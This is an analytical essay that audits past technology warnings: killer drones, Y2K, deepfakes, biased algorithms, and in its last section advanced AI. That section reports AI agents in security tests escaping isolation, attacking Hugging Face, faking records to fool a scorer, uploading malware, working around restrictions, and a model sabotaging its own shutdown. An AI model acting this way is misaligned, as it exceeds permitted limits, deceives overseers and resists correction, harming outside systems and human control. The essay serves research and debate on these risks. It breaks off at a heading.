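The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence and shows why armies want autonomy. A soldier usually flies a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. As the drone drops low near its target, hills and buildings weaken the radio signal and enemy jammers interfere with it, so the drone often misses. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks that vehicle in the video and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails.

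Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need an average of about 1.3 drones for each hit, down from 6.7.

Such drones were still a small part of the total. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine bought in 2024, or roughly one for every 200 of the close to 2 million drones its factories made that year. In 2025 the company Auterion contracted to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits, enough for under 1 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million attack drones the defence ministry planned to buy. Other companies were selling similar kits, so the true share must have been higher.

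Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons by the definition above, because a person chooses the target and the software only chases it, as guided missiles have done for decades. But Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and select targets by itself. The first claim comes from a manufacturer with a product to sell and the second from a country at war with the drone's maker, so neither is ideal evidence. But they agree with ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which reports activists saying in November 2026 that armies had used drones that strike independently in a few instances, but that such use was not widespread.

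Sharkey's prediction of a piecemeal arrival describes this well. An army can start with a drone that holds its course when the signal drops, then add one that follows a target, then one that suggests a target, without ever having to announce that it has a killer robot. Sparrow predicted that promises to keep a human in charge would not last, because the military reasons for building such weapons are also reasons to let them choose their targets. His reasons included the rising speed of battle, though in Ukraine jamming has so far been the stronger pressure toward autonomy.

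### An arms race and a stalled treaty

Rival armies are now developing these weapons in response to each other. Russian and Ukrainian engineers add AI guidance to get past the other side's jammers. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and publicly cited the size of China's forces as the reason.

In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. Creating the command requires legislation, but if Congress doesn't pass it, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.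 The plan is good evidence of a race to build unmanned weapons, but it covers such weapons in general, including those that people fly remotely, so it is not evidence that the United States will let machines choose whom to kill.

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on rules. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

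*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both countries in the title, but in this account Russia was the one that held out to the end. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that others might see it less positively.

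Goose's prediction of a near-term ban was wrong. Fourteen years later, governments have agreed to write a text that may not be binding.

### Terrorists and assassination swarms

Armed groups have adopted drones eagerly. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug cartels have since carried out similar attacks. The Houthi movement in Yemen sends long-range drones to fixed coordinates. People picked the targets in all these attacks, and no well-documented case has emerged of a terrorist or rebel group using a weapon that selects targets itself.

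Sharkey's £250 was a reasonable guess at the price, since a basic attack drone in Ukraine costs a few hundred pounds. Amateurs have been able to afford the parts for years, so cost alone can't explain why terrorists have not built autonomous versions. They probably have little use for them. An army in Ukraine needs autonomy to get drones past jammers, but a terrorist attacking a crowd in a city at peace usually faces no jamming and can steer the drone by hand. Propagandists similarly had little use for political deepfakes in 2018.

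*Slaughterbots* went further and imagined mass killings by swarms. The defence analyst Paul Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked. He accepted that small armed drones were possible, but he doubted that governments would mass-produce them for mass killing or that terrorists could get large numbers of them, and he thought someone would probably find a defence. Russell and colleagues wrote a point-by-point reply. Scharre answered, in a piece also excerpted by CNAS (2018), that people who agree about what a technology can do may still disagree about its consequences, because these depend on politics and institutions as much as on engineering.

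Nine years later, Scharre's argument has held up better than the film's, although the film gave no date and so has not been refuted. Two real operations came close to parts of it. In November 2020 Israel killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a machine gun mounted on a parked truck. According to the *New York Times*, a sniper fired it by satellite from another country, and software corrected for the signal delay. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. President Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. Coordinated swarms exist on a small scale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used one company's software more than 100 times to coordinate a few drones at once, but people still decided whether to strike.

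### Is anyone responsible when a machine kills?

Sparrow's argument is the most philosophical of the warnings. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

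Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers built a machine that forms its own beliefs and learns from experience, so they could not have predicted this act. The commander sent it out but did not order the bombing and could not have foreseen it. The machine did choose the act, but punishing it makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death in it. An army that kills when nobody can be held responsible treats its enemies like vermin, so using such a weapon is wrong, however accurate it is.

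There are two possible objections to Sparrow's argument. The first is that someone can still be blamed. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that ordinary moral thinking about war is enough to decide who. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable seems blameworthy for taking that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous dog is. The second is that not every death needs a culprit. Sparrow himself accepts that accidents happen in war, and condemns only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

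The argument also applies only to machines that have something like beliefs and values of their own. A drone that chases a marked truck has neither, and the soldier who marked the truck is plainly responsible. Human Rights Watch made the more practical claim that existing law would make it difficult, and perhaps unfair, to convict the commander, programmer or manufacturer. No court seems to have tried such a case, so the claim is untested.

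An accident in March 2003 suggests what may happen when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. An American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both men aboard, after the battery's computer mistook the jet for an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry listed many causes, including the computer's rules for classifying targets, the crew's training and a probable fault in the jet's identification equipment. It is hard to punish anyone when many people have each contributed a little, but this problem is familiar from air crashes and hospital deaths, and it can arise without an autonomous machine.

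### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

Arkin proposed to build the law into the weapon with what he called an "ethical governor". Before firing, the machine would answer a series of yes-or-no questions about whether any rule forbade the attack and whether its orders required it. If the attack passed, the machine would estimate its military value and the likely harm to civilians, and fire only if the harm was acceptable and as small as possible while still achieving the military purpose. Arkin thought such a machine might do better than soldiers because it would not be angry or afraid, and could take risks to avoid killing the wrong person.

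Sharkey replied that a machine could meet an almost infinite number of situations among civilians, such as a child pointing her ice cream at a robot to share it. He also feared that armies would use the promise of an artificial conscience to quiet opposition while deploying weapons without one.

Neither Sharkey nor Arkin has been proved right, because no army is known to have fielded such a governor and published how civilians fared. Their positions were closer than their reputations suggest. Sharkey wanted a ban until machines could comply with the law, and Arkin wrote that if the technology could not reduce civilian deaths, "then indeed it should be banned".

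### Lavender and software that recommends targets

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender scored people there on how much their data resembled that of known militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. An officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army often bombed suspects at home with their families, and had accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant.

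The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred names found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must check each target independently and commanders must weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military gain. Outsiders have not examined the program or the records of the strikes. The six officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, and it is hard to see why they would invent them, but they can't show how many deaths were due to Lavender rather than to the rules that commanders set. If those rules allowed strikes that killed families,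 such strikes would have happened even if Lavender had made no errors.

On either account Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and dropped the bombs. A treaty that required a human to approve each strike might not have changed anything. Human Rights Watch described the underlying problem in 2012 as "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. But it was discussing missile defences, whose operators may have half a second to object. The prominent warnings contained little about software that lists people for others to kill, so Lavender is probably best regarded as a missed harm, though the extent of the harm is disputed.

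### Cheap drones flown by people

Small drones under direct human control have done far more documented harm to civilians than autonomous ones. UN human rights monitors in Ukraine found that short-range drones, nearly all flown by a person watching a screen, killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 in 2024. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians, and that the attacks were crimes against humanity.

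Campaigners against killer robots mostly left remote-controlled weapons out of their warnings. Sharkey wrote in 2008 that remote-controlled machines carry "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike". Goose told IPS that drones were different because a human selects the target, and the 2015 letter explicitly excluded them. Other people had protested for years about American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, so the danger of armed drones was well known, but the drones used in those strikes were expensive aircraft that only a few states could fly. Few people foresaw that ordinary soldiers would use drones costing a few hundred dollars to chase individual civilians down a street.

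The attacks around Kherson also count against one of Human Rights Watch's arguments, that human compassion is a check on the killing of civilians and would be lost if people were removed from the decision. Around Kherson, a person with a clear view of the victim made every decision. The attacks show that human control is not enough to protect civilians, though they don't show that a machine would have behaved better.

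### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Weapons that choose and attack their own targets will be feasible within years (2015 letter) | Borne out |
| Armies will use such weapons in battle | Borne out, on a small scale |
| Armies will race to build them | Borne out |
| They will become as common as Kalashnikovs | Open |
| Terrorists and warlords will get them | Open |
| Swarms of small drones will carry out mass assassinations (*Slaughterbots*) | Open |
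| Nobody will be responsible for the deaths they cause | Open |
| Machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers (Arkin) | Open |
| A ban is achievable in the near term (Goose) | Not borne out |

The verdict on battlefield use is the easiest to dispute. If missile defences count, armies have been using autonomous weapons since the 1980s. A reader who distrusts both Saker and Ukrainian intelligence could also reasonably consider the claim unsettled.

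## Did the warnings themselves prevent some of the harm?

Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam will fail within five years. The town repairs the dam, and it is still standing ten years later. Another engineer gives a neighbouring town the same warning, and that town also pays for repairs, although its dam was already sound. Both towns now have the same record of a warning, a large bill and no flood. The first warning was self-defeating, because it led the town to repair a weak dam before it failed, while the second was a false alarm.

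This is a problem for anyone who audits old warnings. To tell the two apart, one would have to know what would have happened if everybody had ignored the warning. Nobody can observe that, but four questions provide indirect evidence:

- Did people act before the date when the harm was expected?
- Did they act on the mechanism that the warning described?
- Did places that did less suffer more?
- Did the parts of the problem that nobody treated get worse?

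Questions about timing and mechanism can only rule out a claim that a warning prevented harm. Late or misdirected repairs can't have saved the dam, but even prompt, careful repairs prevent nothing if the dam was already sound. Looking at people who did little in response to a warning is more informative.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger was real. If it was real, a place that prepared had a 90 per cent chance of escaping harm, and a place that did nothing had a 20 per cent chance. If it was imaginary, every place would have escaped. Learning that a prepared place escaped should lower that person's estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent (0.9 ÷ 1.9). Learning that an unprepared place escaped should lower it from 50 to 17 per cent (0.2 ÷ 1.2).

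Comparing places or industries with and without precautions can mislead if they differed to begin with. For example, life insurers, which the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) does not cover, discriminated more than employers before it passed. Such comparisons can also mislead if one place's precautions protect its neighbours.

### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read the year 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, people feared that payrolls and bank systems would fail, and that chips embedded in lifts, vehicles and factories would stop working at the same moment. Estimates of global spending on preparations range from $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate. When the date came, little happened. In the United States, some Medicare payments were late, some credit cards were billed twice, and a spy satellite system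 worked less well for a time.

*Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), a report by the US Senate's special committee on the Year 2000 problem, judges that the roughly $100 billion Americans spent preparing for Y2K was necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger in print before January 2000, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money had been wasted.

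Both sides accept that the Y2K work came in time and that much of it fixed real date errors. They disagree about what to infer from those who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and later that year its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet computers in Italy kept working, as did those of unprepared schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries.

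The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Other countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and had learned from the countries that started early. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and backup plans had worked better than expected. Countries also under-reported their problems. Thirty-two of them, including Germany and Britain, reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported some. Under-reporting can hide small problems such as faulty invoices, but is very unlikely to have hidden a national power failure.

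Quiggin disputed two common explanations. One was that less prepared countries depended less on computers, which might be true of very poor countries but not of Italy. The other was that they had borrowed American solutions. Quiggin asked why, in that case, Australia hadn't waited and borrowed them too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

Quiggin also thought that there was evidence before 1 January 2000 that critical systems would not fail. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would come during 1999, because many organisations would begin their 2000 financial year then. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would be expected to fail in 2000. This argument is weaker than it looks, because companies had already repaired many of their critical systems.

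Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional inquiry, thought private companies' spending proved that Y2K repairs were worth the money. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes him as saying that boards of directors would never have let companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Quiggin convincingly explains why boards might have allowed it. Managers who skipped the repairs risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke, while those who overspent risked almost nothing, because everyone would credit the repairs for the lack of failures.

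Most embedded chips could not be fixed without scrapping the device, so they come closest to showing what the Y2K bug would have done without repairs. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The most frightening part of the warning was therefore wrong, and repairs were not the reason it didn't come true.

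Y2K repairs probably prevented some harm in large systems that depended on dates, such as payrolls and pensions. Italy repaired its critical systems too, though not to the standard its critics wanted, so its experience doesn't count against this. Programmers who did the repairs still say they found serious faults. One of them, replying to Quiggin's article *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, described problems in software for laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland.

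Quiggin always accepted that organisations should repair their most critical systems in advance, and wanted them to fix the rest only if it failed. The disagreement is about how much of the spending was unnecessary, and nobody has worked that out. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

### Did warnings keep deepfakes out of the 2020 election?

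Meneses makes the boldest claim that warnings about deepfakes prevented the harm. He accepts that the warnings before the 2020 American election were probably exaggerated, but argues that the exaggeration created a climate that kept malicious deepfakes out of the election. He credits social networks' rules against deepfakes, new laws, the difficulty of using the technology at the time, and greater public awareness of disinformation.

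As Meneses partly concedes, the warnings did not make deepfakes hard to produce. Deepfakes would have needed data and computing power even if nobody had warned about them.

The deepfake laws were too narrow to have prevented much harm. According to Meneses, only California and Texas had passed significant ones, and malicious deepfakes were no more of a problem in the other 48 states. A federal act of December 2019 ordered reports on foreign deepfakes and set up a prize for detecting them, but did not ban any deepfakes.

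The networks' rules are a better candidate because they applied everywhere. But when Twitter reported on its election work, it said it had labelled 300,000 tweets as misleading and did not mention deepfakes. Neither Twitter nor Facebook is known to have used its new rules against a deepfake during the campaign. A rule can deter people without being used, and Meneses suggests that automatic filters stopped some deepfakes before anyone saw them. However, the winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes it was tested on. If filters of that quality had blocked many deepfakes, others would have got through, and somebody would probably have noticed.

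Meneses thinks public awareness may be the least important of the four factors. The 2018 midterms had also passed quietly, before the networks' rules or the state laws existed.

Meneses's own sources suggest that propagandists did not need deepfakes, the explanation Tim Hwang had stressed for 2018. In NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020), Hany Farid, an expert on fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, compared a deepfake to a bazooka and ordinary video editing to a slingshot, and said "it turns out the slingshot works". Meneses also quotes a journalist who argued that an AI fake might trigger filters that conventional editing and plain lies would not.

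If that is right, the warnings may have had some effect, but only on which tools people used to make deceptive videos. Voters still saw such videos. A warning that deepfakes would mislead voters in 2020 therefore did not come true, and there is too little evidence to say that the harm was averted.

### Did researchers hold back algorithmic bias?

In his 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar credits researchers with a similar success in machine learning. He argues that the harm stayed small because they showed in advance that careless use would produce predictable biases, proposed ways to reduce them and campaigned against systems that could not be fixed.

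Lazar doesn't measure the harm or how much researchers reduced it. The timing also counts against a strong version of his claim, because courts were already using COMPAS, and American hospitals were already using a biased program to choose patients for extra care, when researchers exposed them. Lazar acknowledges this by saying that researchers intervened "ex ante (or at least early)", but correcting a harm early achieves less than preventing it.

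The best direct evidence that warnings can reduce harm comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii, whose programs often mistook darker-skinned women for men. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which the original study had covered.

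All three companies named in the first audit released new versions of their programs within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, were still making the kind of mistakes that had caused the scandal. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5 per cent.

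The comparison has several weaknesses. A commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out that the comparison does not prove that the first audit caused the improvement. Quartz reported at the time that IBM had told the *Gender Shades* researchers it had already been working on its program for nine months. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows whether they were improving too. IBM, which improved least, still misclassified about 17 per cent of darker-skinned women, not far below Kairos. The companies also knew which photographs the researchers used and could have tuned their programs to those photographs.

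A later audit addresses some of these doubts. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests run in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, by which time Amazon had also been publicly named. When the programs classified people as male or female, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon, and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named. The improvement had therefore carried over to new photographs, and Amazon had apparently caught up after being named.

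The same audit also shows that the improvement was narrow. When Microsoft's and Amazon's programs estimated people's ages, a task nobody had previously audited, the accuracy of each differed by about 29 points between groups, and both were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the faults that outsiders publicly test for.

Together, the two audits are good evidence that naming a company can get it to correct a specific fault. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives another example, reporting that Twitter stopped using an algorithm to crop most photo previews after acknowledging that the results were biased. But these researchers tested products already in use, so their success is little evidence about warnings given before a technology exists. They also measured errors rather than harms such as wrongful arrests. Lazar's broader claim,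 that researchers reduced the total harm from discriminatory programs, is still an open question.

### When "averted" becomes an excuse

If campaigners can say their warning averted the harm whenever a predicted harm doesn't occur, no outcome can prove them wrong, so their claim gives nobody a reason to believe the next warning.

Anyone who claims that a warning prevented harm needs evidence of the danger that does not come from the warning itself, such as a fault that others can reproduce or damage that was already growing. Ideally, documents would also show that somebody changed course because of the warning. Microsoft's blog post about retraining its facial recognition software after *Gender Shades* is a useful example, though a company may have its own reasons for describing events that way. People who acted on the warning should also have fared better than similar people who did not,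 and the claim should address more ordinary explanations, such as that the harmful act was too expensive or not worth the trouble.

The *Gender Shades* follow-up comes closest to meeting this standard, though only for one fault in a few products. Meneses's account of 2020 falls short mainly because its comparison is weak, and Lazar's has no comparison. People who call a warning a false alarm also need to show that those who ignored it came to no harm, as Quiggin tried to do with Italy.

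The fairest way to judge whether a warning prevented harm would be to choose the comparison beforehand. Someone who warns that hiring software will discriminate could name which employers are testing it and which are not, and predict how the two groups' rejection rates will differ in three years. Few people who give warnings do anything like this. It would take little effort, and it would give them evidence if they later claimed credit.

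### What warnings cost

Even a warning that prevents harm may do more harm than good. The year 2000 bug is the most expensive example here, but without a proper evaluation we can't tell whether a modest share of the money was wasted or most of it. The alarm could also have done damage. The Canberra Times reports that the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers. Precautions can also injure people directly, as the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did.

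Warnings about deepfakes can also do harm. In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not make people better at spotting fakes, but did make them more likely to think real videos were fake. These were short online experiments, so they can't show whether years of news coverage have had the same effect. If they have, people who warned about the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake, have helped to increase it.

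## How have warnings about advanced AI fared so far?

The most serious warnings about advanced AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, so events can't confirm or refute them. But these warnings also included smaller claims about how AI systems would behave, what people would do with them and how fast they would improve. Five contain enough such claims to check against events up to late 2026.

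| Claim | Made in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed AI systems will use harmful means that nobody intended | 2008 | Borne out |
| Nearly all powerful AI systems will resist being switched off | 2008 | Open |
| Superintelligent AI will by default lead to existential catastrophe | 2014 | Open |
| AI will make fraud and cyberattacks cheaper and better targeted | 2018 | Borne out, somewhat late |
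| AI propaganda will undermine truthful public debate | 2018 | Open |
| People could use language models to mass-produce fake news and spam | 2019 | Borne out |
| AI will become better than people at persuasion | 2023 | Borne out |
| Computers could do 47 per cent of American jobs within a decade or two | 2013 | Open |
| AI could push American unemployment to 10–20 per cent by 2030 | 2025 | Open |
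| AI will advance at the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario | 2025 | Overstated for 2025, open after that |

### Omohundro's chess robot

In March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference of AI researchers that even a machine built to play chess could be dangerous. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, describes several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

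The argument applies even to a chess robot with no malice, which picks whatever actions are likely to win it more games. It can't win while it is off, and it could win more with extra computing power. If it is clever enough to work this out, it will try to stop people unplugging it and will take computing power wherever it can. The transcript of the talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), also predicts that the robot will break into other machines and copy itself, but gives no date.

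Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligent machine would probably find it useful to survive, keep its final goal, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever that goal was. He saw reason to fear that the "default outcome" would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom hedged most of this, and that resources can be useful to a machine even if it isn't likely to seek them. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much of them and probably fail. Similarly, a machine that only wants to deliver a quart of milk quickly would waste time by seizing power first. Gallow also argues that a perfectly rational machine with random desires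 would tend to keep those desires, keep its options open and leave little to chance, but would have no general bias towards surviving or acquiring resources. However, the desires of real systems are not random, because developers train them for particular tasks, so people have to observe these systems to find out how they behave.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on a computer by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)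 gives their findings.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check their method. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer.

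Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and found none that alerted one.

Omohundro's account fits part of this well. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details, which they could use for whatever came next. But the agents did not protect themselves as Omohundro's chess robot would. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Agents willing to make such sacrifices for each other may be easier to switch off one at a time but harder to control as a group.

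METR's findings are less certain than the figures make them seem. The agents' records were so long that the researchers relied on an AI model to read most of them, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope.

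### Recklessness or a drive for power?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. In the process, the model also tried to find money for a phone number it needed to open an account.

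Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July and considered them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Another model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

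Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. The OpenAI agents look more reckless than power-seeking. A reckless agent causes harm to finish its task and has no use for power afterwards, while a power-seeking agent would gather power even when the task did not require it, and would try to keep it. One of the OpenAI agents' main organisers seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face after a search there found nothing useful for the tests, though its run may simply have ended. METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in a June progress report, before the break-in. It reported that agents routinely deceived people or overreached to complete hard tasks, but that METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

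Resistance to being switched off has also appeared mainly in artificial scenarios. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. This shows the behaviour is possible, but it is far from showing that "almost every" powerful system would resist, as Omohundro claimed. His claim about harmful means has much better support, at least for some leading models.

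### The sceptical and the worried reading

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats both companies' incidents mainly as containment failures. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* cites an analyst who doubts that the models were escaping on their own.

Sceptics can cite a good deal of evidence. The companies had told the models to hack, had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions, and had failed to cut the models off from the internet. The impossible tasks pushed OpenAI's agents towards cheating. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated systems, and its newer models behave better. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for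 two later models.

Worried readers pay more attention to what the agents did after the barriers failed. Hundreds of agents joined an attack that they had often described as out of bounds. The agents had faked passages in about 7 per cent of the records METR examined. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but a similar technique could deceive a human investigator. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

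The agents' abilities also seemed to have grown quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without the company's permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode recorded in May, says that a researcher testing Anthropic's defences found models "comically bad" at key steps. Two months later, agents were coordinating an attack that lasted days. But hiding inside an AI company is a different task from attacking another one, so this comparison probably exaggerates the change.

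Much of the disagreement is about whether behaviour in hacking tests carries over to other work. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use. But OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction, though it called the impact minimal. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside attacks, although attacks account for most of the serious harm on record.

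It is still unknown whether AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the incidents, agents got around limits and worked together without permission. These are partial precursors of a loss of control, so they should raise estimates of its probability, though by how much is disputed. That depends largely on whether more capable systems will keep serving their current task or acquire longer-term aims, which no incident so far has tested.

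### Misuse of language models

In February 2018, 26 researchers led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered technology that was plausible within five years. They expected attacks to become "especially effective, finely targeted, difficult to attribute". A fraudster who writes a convincing letter to each victim can reach only a few people a day, and AI would remove that limit. The researchers also feared that AI propaganda would make it harder for democracies to sustain truthful debate.

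A year later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in the same style. The company withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as producing misleading news, spam and online abuse. A *Guardian* headline said the program might be "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full one in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

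The delay probably prevented little. In August 2019 two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a similar model trained with about $50,000 of computing, and no surge in fake text followed. GPT-2's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so propagandists had little reason to use it. The headline's version of the warning therefore proved wrong, but OpenAI's more cautious version came true a few years later with better models.

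In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues tested personalised scam emails on 101 volunteers. When AI researched the recipients and wrote the emails by itself, 54 per cent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary spam. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical data others needed to investigate, but the Hugging Face break-in has since shown that agents can carry out a long intrusion without human help.

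Brundage, Avin and colleagues were therefore right about criminal use of AI, though most of the strong evidence dates from after the five years their forecast covered. Its scale is harder to judge, because the FBI's figures miss cases where the victim did not realise AI was involved.

AI propaganda has had less visible success. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. OpenAI has an interest in saying so and sees only its own users, but its account fits the record of election deepfakes.

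### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

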